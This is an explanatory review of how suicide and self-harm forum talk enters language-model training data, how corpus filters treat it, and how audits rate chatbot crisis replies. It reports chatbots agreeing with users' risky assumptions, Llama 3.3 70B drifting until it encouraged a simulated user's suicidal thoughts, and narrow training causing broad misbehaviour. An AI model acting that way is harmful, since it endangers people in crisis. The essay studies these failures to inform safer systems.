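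Users misspell words to get past moderators, and a filter that relies on a fixed list will miss the new spellings. But some altered hashtags on TikTok led to videos about recovery, presumably because those users also feared being blocked. A filter that treated unusual spelling as a sign of harm would remove the text of those videos too.

### What members gain

Members of pro-choice forums often reject the accusation that they encourage suicide. In the discussions that Marsh and colleagues read, members said that they help people recover or seek help, that the problems driving people to suicide lie outside the forum, and that finding company can itself keep someone alive.

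Durkee and colleagues describe a study by Baker and Fortune, who interviewed ten regular visitors to self-injury and suicide forums. The visitors found empathy, fellowship and ways of coping there. Such a sample would not include people who had a bad experience and left. In *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, one young person called reading a chat room about self-harm and suicidal behaviour "a nice little comfort blanket".

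The same study also included interviews with 20 people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. They were in more serious danger and tended to avoid conversation and offers of help, looking for factual information instead. If this is common, the people at greatest risk write little of the forum text that a model learns from, and their messages to a chatbot may hardly resemble forum conversations.

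Reviews report mixed effects. Of the 14 articles on forums that Marchant and colleagues reviewed, nine reported a positive influence and five reported both good and bad effects. Five of the nine positive articles used SharpTalk, so the nine represent only five independent studies. The review covered dedicated support forums, so it provides little evidence about communities that promote suicide.

In *Predictors of psychological improvement on non-professional suicide message boards* (2016), Niederkrotenthaler, Gould and colleagues coded and compared 1,182 threads from four pro-suicide boards, one neutral board and two boards against suicide. On the pro-suicide boards, people who replied tended to show signs of suicidality similar to those of the person who had opened the thread. This resemblance was weaker on the other boards. The Medical University of Vienna's statement about the study, *Online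 offerings can facilitate psychological improvement in suicidal people* (2016), reports benefits mainly on the boards against suicide, but also quotes Niederkrotenthaler's advice not to demonise forums run by lay people.

After statistical adjustment, the odds that the person seemed better by the end of a thread were about four times as high when replies gave constructive advice. They were 2.3 times as high when replies offered alternatives to suicide, 2.2 times with sympathy and 1.6 times with active listening. As on ReachOut, people who were already recovering may have drawn different replies. These categories could still help developers sort training text, because a reply that wishes someone a peaceful end may be sympathetic but offer no alternative to suicide.

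## How much of this conversation ends up in training data?

Much of the web text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. Developers usually clean it into a smaller corpus before training. C4, an older corpus, uses a single snapshot from April 2019, while FineWeb covers crawls up to June 2025. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which excludes much of social media. Support groups that only members can read will therefore be missing from the archive.

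### Counting the pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. An earlier audit, *What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), covered 5.8 million pages but looked only for hate speech and sexual content. Mendu and colleagues added self-inflicted harm, which they define to include suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. A page is "toxic" if it promotes the harm, as pro-anorexia communities do, and "topical" if it discusses it without promoting it, as clinical guidelines and recovery programmes do. All other pages are "safe".

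| Corpus | Toxic (self-inflicted harm) | Topical (self-inflicted harm) | Topical pages per toxic page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| C4 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.8 |
| FineWeb | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.8 |

FineWeb has the highest toxic share even though its makers cleaned it, and self-inflicted harm is its largest category of toxic text. One reason is that cleaning removes a lot of dull material, such as shopping pages, which raises the share of everything else. Mendu and colleagues found relatively more shopping pages in Common Crawl, and more pages about health and society in the two cleaned corpora. If the samples are comparable, a page labeled toxic was about 1.8 times as likely as an average page to be kept in FineWeb's cleaning, and a topical page about three times as likely. In C4, a toxic page was less than half as likely as an average page to be kept.

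These percentages cover far more than crisis conversation. *GneissWeb* (2025) puts FineWeb at 15 trillion tokens, so 1.6% would be about 240 billion tokens if the pages were of average length. By comparison, Shimgekar and colleagues collected about 12 million words of posts and comments from ten months of r/SuicideWatch. Forums of that size could supply only a very small share of the total. Extreme dieting and suicidal ideation together make up 91% of the toxic pages on self-inflicted harm, but Mendu and colleagues do not separate the two, and many of the pages may be diet advice with no conversation.

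The audit measured only what the pages were about. It did not count forum threads or examine how people replied. The researchers later used excerpts from the pages to test how models continue harmful text. The audit shows that these corpora contain a lot of text about self-harm, but not how much of that text is one person answering another.

### How wrong the labels could be

To check GPT-4o's labels, two specialists classified 491 pages by hand. For toxic self-harm pages, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.59 (59% of the pages it flagged belonged in the category) and a recall of 0.83 (it flagged 83% of the pages that belonged there). The simplest correction is to multiply the reported share by precision and divide by recall, which lowers FineWeb's share from 1.6% to about 1.1%.

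That figure is uncertain because only 12 of the 491 pages were toxic for self-harm. The scores are consistent with ten of those pages found, two missed and seven false alarms. With so few pages, sampling error alone means the true precision could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

The choice of pages matters even more. Mendu and colleagues balanced their test set by topic, and precision depends on how many harmless pages there are to mislabel. If the seven false alarms were spread evenly over the 479 other pages, GPT-4o would wrongly flag about 1.5% of harmless pages, and only about 0.2% of FineWeb would be toxic for self-harm. That error rate must be an overestimate, because GPT-4o flagged just 0.4% of C4 in total. If all seven false alarms instead came from the 38 test pages that discussed self-harm without promoting it, few pages in FineWeb would be at risk of the same mistake,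 and the true share would stay close to 1.6%. A larger random sample of pages, labelled by hand, would narrow the range.

It is also unclear whether a person's own disclosure of suicidal thoughts would be labelled toxic. Mendu and colleagues count "suicidal ideation" as toxic, and the term ordinarily means thoughts of suicide, which people disclose on support forums. Their definitions classify romanticising suicide as toxic and clinical material as topical, but don't mention people describing their own despair. Each page gets a single label for each harm, so if GPT-4o labelled a disclosure toxic, the kind replies underneath it would share the label, and a developer who removed toxic pages would lose both.

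Random samples can also miss rare clusters of harmful pages, such as a single small forum, according to Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*. They propose a searchable index of the entire corpus instead, and built one for 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text. Most searches took milliseconds. A similar index of English text would let researchers look up particular support forums and read the threads included in the corpus.

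### What the cleaning removes

None of the main filters in the open corpora C4, FineWeb and Dolma specifically targets self-harm, but they affect crisis talk through rules written for other purposes.

C4 drops any page that contains a word from a list of mostly sexual and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared versions of C4 with and without this rule. The rule removed about 8% of pages, cutting the total from 395 million to 365 million, but it removed 21% of tokens. The removed pages were, on average, more than three times as long as those kept. Long pages have more chances to contain a listed word, so busy forum threads are at particular risk. If one comment in a hundred used such a word, a page with 50 comments would have about a 40% chance of removal.

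C4's blocklist includes the word "sex", so the filter could remove a thread in which someone describes sexual abuse. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, Dodge and colleagues found that only 31% belonged to largely sexual groups of documents. Others dealt with medicine, health or law. The filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A model trained on C4 would therefore see less of how people write about distress in African American and Hispanic-aligned English.

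FineWeb blocks adult sites by web address, according to *FineWeb2* (2025) and *GneissWeb*, although Mendu and colleagues describe it as filtering by keyword. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains the reasons for blocking by address and warns that word lists remove too much legal and medical text. Under address filtering, a forum stays in unless its address is blocked, whatever its members write. FineWeb also omits C4's rule that every line must end in a full stop or similar mark. Forum members often leave these marks out, so more of their writing probably survives. Both differences from C4 may help explain why FineWeb has more self-harm text.

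*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. The team trained two small classifiers on a public set of toxic comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise explicit content. They deleted every sentence that scored above 0.4, which removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the web text. This takes the swearing out of a thread and leaves the rest, whereas C4 would discard the whole page. A far stricter threshold gave better benchmark results but would have removed 29% to 35% of the text, so the team chose the looser one to reach its target size.

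Filters like these can easily miss friendly encouragement to starve, as Lerman and colleagues found with toxicity scores. Checks on a page's form don't help much either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines pages from tools that feed web crawlers deliberately faulty text, and concludes that the cleaning steps do not distinguish it from sound text of the same kind. It also traced one such page from Common Crawl into FineWeb by matching the time stamp to the second. Researchers could trace a support thread the same way.

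In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of filtering strategy, from word lists to human review. They then ran seven filters on samples from Common Crawl and counted how often each removed sentences that mention named people. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. All the word lists and toxicity classifiers tended to remove mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

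The vulnerable groups in this survey are people who face discrimination, so it did not measure how much text by people in distress is lost. It does show that the choice of filter greatly affects which text is removed. Another common classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's type of classifier flagged. A quality filter that favours pages popular on Reddit removed 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

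### What happens to a thread

Forum conversations can also enter a corpus without passing through a web crawl. About 3% of Dolma's tokens come from an archive of Reddit posts and comments written between 2005 and 2023. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues publish the rules they used to select these posts and comments, so readers can work out roughly what would happen to a thread from r/SuicideWatch.

Dolma's length rule matters most. It drops opening posts shorter than 400 characters and comments shorter than 500 (about 90 words). In the threads that Shimgekar and colleagues collected, a typical post is well above the minimum, but a typical reply is only 22 words. If earlier threads were similar, Dolma would keep many of the disclosures but drop most of the replies, including both brief words of comfort and one-line encouragement to die. The remaining replies would be long, perhaps personal stories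 or detailed advice, and would poorly represent how members usually respond.

Comments also need at least three more upvotes than downvotes. Developers have selected text by votes since at least GPT-2, which, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), was trained on pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of three or more. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues chose their rule partly because low-scoring comments are more likely to provoke heated exchanges. In a support forum, the rule may also exclude good replies in quiet threads, where few people vote. It could also make questions rarer, since they drew fewer likes on TalkLife.

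Dolma excludes 26,123 communities that Reddit had banned or that contained a lot of explicit content, including any in which more than 10% of posts carried an adult label. This probably keeps out some pro-self-harm communities, but it could also exclude support forums whose members use the adult label as a content warning. The list of excluded communities is public.

Dolma's privacy and duplication rules seem likely to reduce the number of crisis referrals in the corpus. The software treats phone numbers as personal information. On web pages, it replaces them with a placeholder, or drops the page if it contains more than five pieces of personal information, as a directory of helplines might. It deletes a Reddit comment if it detects a phone number there, including a full-length helpline number. Dolma also removes repeated paragraphs from web pages and repeated comments from Reddit, so most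 copies of a standard crisis notice that appears on thousands of pages would be lost. A model trained on this corpus would have fewer chances to learn the stock referral that chatbots give.

The selected text then loses its structure. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues tried three ways of turning a Reddit thread into training documents:

- Every post and comment becomes a separate document.
- The comments form a dialogue, and the opening post is a separate document.
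- The opening post and all its comments form one document.

Posts and replies were kept as separate documents because small models trained on them in that form did better on benchmarks, possibly because the formatting used to join them hurt performance. None of those benchmarks tested replies to someone in distress. The separation is a serious loss for learning conversational norms. If a disclosure and its reply are in unrelated documents, a model can learn what despair and sympathy sound like, but these documents give it no direct evidence that one follows the other.

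The training data for OPT, a 2022 language model, included more of the exchange. According to Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, OPT's developers took only the longest chain of comments in each Reddit thread, which cut the data by 66%. A chain shows who answered whom but omits other replies to the same post. When three people each answer a disclosure once, two of their replies are lost. If two members start arguing, their argument may become the longest chain and the only discussion kept.

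Web pages in Common Crawl can preserve a thread in order, but the software that extracts text from the page's code may drop usernames or indentation. Without names in the Swedish thread that Westerlund and colleagues studied, a model might treat the man's second thoughts as someone else's reply.

Dolma excludes anything that an author deleted or a moderator removed. This keeps many cruel replies out of the training data, but it also removes any sign that the community rejected them, which a reader of r/SuicideWatch might notice from the missing comments.

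### What companies don't disclose

Researchers can inspect C4, FineWeb and Dolma, but not the corpora behind the best-known chatbots. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports describe filtering less fully than earlier ones did. They list Claude, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 among the models whose reports do not mention filtering for harm. Google's report on Gemma mentions only rules and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality content, which is too general to show whether suicide forums were kept or removed.

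Even the published reports can be read in different ways. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues note that OpenAI used word lists and classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies from GPT-4's pretraining data, but Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey lists GPT-4 as having no published information about this. Meta reported the proportions of web pages, books and code in the data for its first LLaMA model. For Llama 2, it disclosed the total size of the data and said it had excluded data from Meta's own users, but it didn't name the sources it had used. It apparently didn't filter for toxicity before training and left the problem to a later stage. The newest models in the survey date from late 2024, so it can't show how companies handle crisis talk in 2026.

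Licensed data adds to the uncertainty. The GPT-4 Technical Report says that some of the model's data came from outside providers, and the PaLM 2 Technical Report lists conversational data among its sources. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues found no further detail on where either came from. A forum that sells access to its own database could supply the order of replies, the votes, the authors' identities and perhaps posts that moderators removed. A developer with such data could train on whole crisis conversations, including the short replies that Dolma's rules discard. FineWeb's page counts would then be a poor guide to how much crisis conversation that developer's models had been trained on.

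## How could community norms become a model's default reply?

Pro-self-harm communities probably supply only a small part of the crisis conversation in a training corpus, but they could still have a large influence on the replies to users who write the way their members do. This is because a model that predicts text well gives most weight to sources that resemble the preceding text.

### Weighing the sources

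Suppose a corpus takes its crisis conversation from three sources: peer-support forums, pro-self-harm forums, and clinical pages where professionals answer readers' questions. To predict the reply to a message, a base model has to estimate which source the message came from and how people there usually answer. The two estimates combine like this:

P(reply | message) = the sum, over all sources, of P(source | message) × P(reply | source, message)

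P stands for probability, and the bar means "given". The first factor comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. The rule multiplies each source's share of the data by the probability that someone there would write this message, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The second factor is the community's conversational norm.

For example, the message might contain insider language, such as members' nicknames for an illness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such language appears in one in a hundred messages on peer forums, one in five on pro-self-harm forums and one in a thousand on clinical pages.

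| Source | Share of the data | Probability of such a message | Product | Weight given the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer forums | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00700 | 62% |
| Pro-self-harm forums | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.00400 | 35% |
| Clinical pages | 0.28 | 0.001 | 0.00028 | 2% |

The pro-self-harm forums get about 35% of the weight, though they make up only 2% of the data. Peer forums supply 35 times as much text, but their members are only a twentieth as likely to write such a message.

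Suppose 40% of replies on the pro-self-harm forums encourage harm, 1% on peer forums, and none on clinical pages. The model would then encourage harm in about 15% of its replies to this message. If the same person had used ordinary words that were equally common in all three sources, the figure would be 1.5%. Two people in the same danger could therefore get very different replies, and a test that used only plainly worded messages would miss most of the problem.

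Longer conversations could increase the weight of the pro-self-harm forums further. If the person's next message contained a second, independent cue of the same strength, that weight would rise to 92%. Real cues overlap, since someone who knows one insider term probably knows others, so the actual increase would be smaller.

The result also depends on who else uses the insider language. For instance, some TikTok users put altered hashtags on videos about recovery. If 5% of peer-forum messages contained this language instead of 1%, the weight of the pro-self-harm forums would be only 10%.

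*PICLe* (2024) uses the same reasoning to make a model adopt a chosen persona. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on statements that fit the persona, selects statements that are much more probable under the copy than under the original, and adds them to the prompt as examples. A user who writes in a community's language may supply similar examples unintentionally.

A base model with these weights would usually settle into the voice of one of the three sources rather than blending all three, because each word it writes becomes part of the text it has to continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a similar effect in chatbots, where a response that starts by complying with a harmful request will probably go on complying. In a crisis conversation, the opening words may do less to determine the voice, because a sentence of sympathy would suit a peer-support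 forum and a pro-suicide one equally well.

The mixture could also help explain why chatbots agree with people when they shouldn't. Pucci and colleagues worry that models reinforce users' assumptions, even risky ones. On pro-suicide boards, the people who reply tend to resemble the person who opened the thread, so a model that predicts such threads well would learn to agree. But post-training that rewards the replies that users like could produce the same habit without any forum text.

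### From many voices to one assistant

Real models don't store a list of sources, and communities don't divide neatly into three kinds. Chu and colleagues tuned copies of a model on tweets from six communities. On their questionnaire, the copy tuned on the pro-eating-disorder community had a concern score of 45.0, compared with 13.3 for the copy tuned on critics of diet culture. The copy tuned on a community about keto and other diets scored 33.3 and met the same three high-risk criteria as the pro-eating-disorder copy. Fairly ordinary diet talk might therefore push a model in the same direction as openly harmful communities do.

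A model can also combine what it learned from different sources, such as a nurse's knowledge and a peer's tone, in a reply that resembles no single source. When a corpus separates messages from their replies, as Dolma does with Reddit, the model gets little direct evidence for the second factor in the formula.

The formula also covers only the base model. Marks and colleagues describe what happens next in their persona selection model. In this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly talk to this character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across the documents one speaker writes.

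Under a strict version of this account, post-training is further Bayesian updating. Suppose a developer trains the model on a reply that is 100 times as likely to appear on a clinical page as on a peer forum, and 1,000 times as likely as on a pro-self-harm forum. This one example would raise the weight of the clinical pages in the table from 2% to 79% and cut that of the pro-self-harm forums from 35% to 1%. After thousands of such examples, the clinical pages would have almost all the weight.

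Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong, but some evidence supports it. Post-trained models still behave much like base models when the input doesn't look like a chat. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a bare request for a poem about cats, it continued the request as if it were a line in a programmer's notebook file. This suggests that much of the original text predictor remains after post-training.

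Other evidence suggests that post-training does more than select a character. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. The task was to work out a dice probability if the coin landed heads, or to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had evidently spread to text the model was writing as the user.

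Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found a few internal features, some related to refusal, that appear only in post-trained models. If a model refuses to talk to a suicidal user because of such a feature, the refusal may not come from any community's norms.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models represent the Assistant. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the model's internal activity for each role and looked for the main ways the roles differed. In all three models, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. Consultants, reviewers and analysts were near the Assistant's end of this scale, and ghosts, bards and hermits were near the other end.

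The base version of Gemma 2 27B showed nearly the same pattern when it processed the same answers. Lu and colleagues infer that these differences between personas come from pretraining. But the post-trained version had written the answers, so some of the similarity may come from the shared text. In base models, moving activity towards the Assistant's end mostly brought out helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches.

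If the Assistant did develop from characters like these, its default reply to distress might come more from how consultants talk to clients than from how forum members talk to each other. This is speculative, because Lu and colleagues did not trace any role to particular documents.

They also found that post-training ties models only loosely to the Assistant character. Models stayed in character during coding and how-to questions, but reliably drifted from it when users made emotional disclosures. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted further from the Assistant until it encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Limiting the model's internal activity to a normal range along the scale reduced the problem.

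The strict Bayesian version doesn't easily explain this, because a single conversation should hardly outweigh thousands of training examples. But the experiment doesn't show where the model learned to reply like that. It could have learned it from pro-suicide forums or from tragic fiction, or it may have just been agreeing with the user.

*The Assistant Axis* also describes the Assistant as a mix of many character types. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers could end up with values that nobody intended. On this view, post-training could produce an assistant that combines forum and clinical norms. It could sound like a counsellor and still play down self-harm, as some forum members do.

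Two other studies suggest that pretraining supplies much of the material. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. Patterns from early in pretraining could still strengthen or weaken those traits when the researchers added them to the finished, post-trained model. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts its strength. The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because a pattern that researchers can still amplify by hand may have little effect on the model's ordinary replies.

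*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could detect emotion from internal activity as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones, so the ability to recognize distress seems to come from pretraining. This doesn't show that the way a model replies also comes from pretraining, since Goel and colleagues found that telling a model what a post expressed did not reliably make its reply safer.

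### What base models do with text about self-harm

Mendu and colleagues, who counted the pages about self-harm in three corpora, also tested how base models continue such text. For their benchmark, HAVOC, they took 10,376 snippets from the pages they had audited and had a language model cut each one where the continuation was most likely to be harmful. Six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families then continued each snippet for 200 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.

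GPT-4o labelled each snippet on its own, and then the snippet and continuation together. If the combined text promoted a harm, the researchers counted it as a leak. These are the average rates for the six models:

| Kind of harm | Leaks when the snippet was not toxic | Leaks when the snippet was already toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted harm | 14.8% | 72.0% |
| Ideological harm | 13.7% | 60.5% |
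| Sexual harm | 10.7% | 79.9% |
| Illegal activities | 10.5% | 73.8% |
| Hate and violence | 7.3% | 64.8% |

Self-inflicted harm had the highest leak rate of any category when the snippet was not itself toxic. Mendu and colleagues say the first column covers every snippet that did not promote the harm, including those on unrelated subjects. But their leak rate for self-inflicted harm over all snippets was 6.3%, which is lower than both figures in the table and so can't be an average of them. The 14.8% probably covers only snippets that discussed self-harm without promoting it. The rate for snippets with no self-harm content was 2.5%.

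The mixture would predict the jump from 15% to 72%, since a snippet that already promotes self-harm is strong evidence that the rest of the page will too. But the jump is weak support because GPT-4o judged the whole text, including the snippet. A harmful snippet could lead it to label the text toxic regardless of how the model continued it.

The label also covers fairly mild statements. In one published example, Gemma continued a passage about manufacturers' research on microwave ovens by adding that the manufacturers were not interested in studying the harm to food and health. This counted as a leak. GPT-4o also mislabelled many whole pages as toxic for self-harm, so the true leak rate may be lower.

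Continuing a web page also differs from answering a user. If someone writes on a blog that they have started skipping meals, the same person usually wrote the next sentence. A harmful continuation shows that the model can carry on the writer's train of thought, but it doesn't show how the model would reply to the writer.

The snippets don't represent ordinary messages either, because the researchers cut them to bring out the worst. A model that always chooses the most probable token also produces only one of its possible continuations. A source with 35% of the weight might never show up in such a test, but would show up often in a chatbot that samples words according to their probability.

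A closer test would put disclosures into a dialogue. Marks and colleagues mention an older method that makes a base model act as a rough assistant by first showing it fourteen conversations with a helpful one. Researchers could place the same disclosure under a forum heading, in a plain dialogue, and after those sample conversations. Comparing the replies would show how much the setting changes the probability of each kind of reply.

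### Training on what forum members write back

Two experiments come closer to conversation by training models on forum replies. Chandra and colleagues drew the posts and advice in their dataset, COPES, from 55 mental-health communities on Reddit. *LLUMI* uses more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch alone. Both start from models that had already been post-trained, so they can show whether forum replies change a finished assistant, but not whether norms from pretraining survive post-training.

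For COPES, Chandra and colleagues kept posts with at least three comments and dropped comments with a net score below one. GPT-4.1 merged the remaining comments into replies, and the researchers trained three small models on 3,118 of these replies. To measure the effect, they used another language model to split each new reply into separate recommendations. They counted a recommendation as agreeing with the community if it closely resembled advice members had given on similar posts.

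| Model | Agreement before training | After training on replies | After further training on preferred and rejected replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The two general-purpose models changed a good deal, but MediPhi, which Microsoft had trained on medical text, barely changed. It already agreed with the community about as often as Qwen did after training. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model learned its advice from a forum, because much of what Reddit users recommend is also standard medical advice.

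The models shifted unevenly from soothing advice to practical steps. For posts about trauma and abuse, all three models gave emotion-focused advice most often after training, although Gemma gave it less often than before.

Some of the shift towards practical advice probably came from GPT-4.1. It had instructions to focus on "good and actionable ideas", so it would have used little from comments that only offered company. The instructions also allowed it to write "I've found that" when passing on what a commenter had learned from experience. A model trained on such replies could learn to claim experiences it has never had.

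In this experiment, forum data affected the models' advice more clearly than their tone. Chandra and colleagues compared the emotional vocabulary of the models' replies with that of the merged replies. Gemma's vocabulary moved about 14% closer after the first round of training, but the changes in the other two models were not statistically significant.

Votes are a more direct record of what a community approves of. *LLUMI* first trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model, on 42,503 well-liked comments. It then built 4,390 pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Some pairs contrasted a comment from the top 2% by score with one from the bottom 15%. Others used a popular human comment as the preferred reply and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. Chandra and colleagues had also considered using downvoted comments as bad examples but found them unreliable. Instead, they had GPT-4.1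 write deliberately bad replies that, for instance, trivialised the problem or blamed the person.

Crowd workers then rated replies from the community, from GPT-5-nano and from the tuned model on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Community | GPT-5-nano | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
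| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

The community's replies scored lowest on every quality, and the tuned model scored close to GPT-5-nano. The largest gap was in practical guidance. But r/SuicideWatch discourages its members from recommending particular remedies, so the raters may have been marking people down for following the rules. The tuned model's high score suggests that it did not learn this norm, even though it was trained on comments the community liked.

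The raters were 210 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, and the study did not include the people who wrote the posts. Someone reading about a stranger's despair may prefer a thorough, well-organised answer, while the person who wrote the post might prefer a short reply from somebody who has had a similar experience.

*LLUMI* then used these ratings to make 675 more training pairs, so the model was now learning crowd workers' preferences as well as those of r/SuicideWatch. In a second round of rating, on different posts, the new model scored 4.41 for empathy and 4.06 for connection, slightly above GPT-5-nano's 4.34 and 3.97, but neither difference was statistically significant. The new model's replies were also longer, averaging 331 words, up from 239.

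The tuned models didn't write like the community either. A classifier that scores formality from 0 to 1 rated the community's replies at 0.53, GPT-5-nano's at 0.63 and both tuned models' at about 0.98. The tuned models' replies were also more analytical and less personal. This is strong evidence that training on a forum's favourite comments isn't enough to make a model write like the forum.

It is harder to say what the training did change, because the comparison left out untuned Mistral. The model may have been just as formal before tuning, or more so, and it might also have received high ratings for empathy.

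A second *LLUMI* model revises replies that people have drafted. GPT-5-nano wrote the model's training examples under instructions that, among other things, banned suggesting hotlines or other crisis resources. Raters preferred the model's revisions to the original comments in 82% of comparisons, but gave them only 2.7 out of 5 for keeping the writer's style. If the model rarely refers anyone to a helpline, the likely reason is the ban in GPT-5-nano's instructions rather than a norm of the forum.

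*LLUMI* warns that votes could reinforce harm in communities that reward it. The experiment by Chu and colleagues makes this plausible, although it used tweets rather than votes or replies. They mixed each community's tweets with 52,000 general examples, so the tweets made up at most 16% of the training data. They also removed hashtags, which left few tweets that named the topics they later asked about. The tuned models still wrote about those topics in a recognisable way. An annotator with expertise in eating-disorder communities compared their tweets with those of an untuned model given 250 of the community's tweets in its prompt, and judged the tuned model's tweet a better match in 248 of 300 cases.

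None of these experiments measured a default reply, because the instructions always specified the kind of answer. Chandra and colleagues told their models to act as supportive Reddit users, even before training. *LLUMI* told its model to write a supportive Reddit comment, and Chu and colleagues asked theirs what they would tweet.

Such instructions may also limit what a model learns. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training on insecure computer code made models behave badly in unrelated situations. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it was then no longer a sign of bad character. Similarly, a model trained on forum replies under the instruction to write like a Reddit user may learn to write that way only when asked. Pretraining text has no such instruction, so it could affect the model's default reply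 more than these experiments suggest.

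## How do current models reply, and where do their habits come from?

Audits of finished chatbots come closer to measuring how a model replies by default, because most auditors send a distressed message without telling the model how to answer. Audits repeatedly find the same habits, but explaining them is harder because auditors rarely have access to the model's training data.

### What the newest audits found

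*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), an October article in TIME magazine, reported on new research showing that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to point people to help. The research was very probably *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a test that the company Scale AI published the same month with the same main finding. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, nearly all of them either one or three messages long. The researchers gave these to 25 models from ten developers, with only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant.

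For each conversation, a clinician settled on a list of about ten things a good reply should do and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models then checked the final reply against the list. A reply's score is the combined weight of the items it met, as a percentage of the total weight. The median model scored 71.4% and the best 88.4%. Reference replies that the clinicians edited scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the list as they worked.

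The scores differed greatly by type of item:

| What the clinicians looked for | Median model | Best model on this item |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognises the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calms the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Adds a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

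The models did best when they only had to avoid doing something. The disclaimer row matters less than it seems to, because the software that drafted the lists included a disclaimer item in nearly all of them.

In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every item on recognising the crisis, its final reply missed at least one item on resources. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, such as a crisis line, a professional or a trusted person. The other 5.5% offered none, or about 2% of all the conversations where a model recognised the crisis. More often, the model made a generic suggestion where the clinician wanted a specific service or a safety step.

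Longer replies also scored higher because they met more items. A typical model wrote a median of 320 words, while the top-scoring model wrote 747, which someone in crisis may not read. The scores only weakly matched clinicians' opinions on whether they would send a reply.

Other audits have mostly had similar results, though they use different standards. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a 2025 study with simulated teenagers. General chatbots failed to refer them to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots, which play a character, did worse. GeekWire reports on a 2026 benchmark from mpathic, a company that sells this kind of testing. The benchmark also covers eating disorders. In its tests, leading models generally avoided harm and often detected distress, but fell short of what a clinician would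 call adequate.

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers, 15 of them preprints, found in searches up to December 2025. Chatbots generally did well on empathy and validation, but their replies were often generic. They did not assess risk on their own initiative and often took several turns to refer someone to a crisis service. They performed worst when the risk was moderate or the person only hinted at it. No chatbot suggested, without being asked, that the person limit their access to lethal means.

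### Stock replies and missed hints

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at wording. They sent each of just over 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets to five models three times. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, one of the five, scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Its own replies received the lowest average score, so the scoring doesn't seem to have been biased in its favour.

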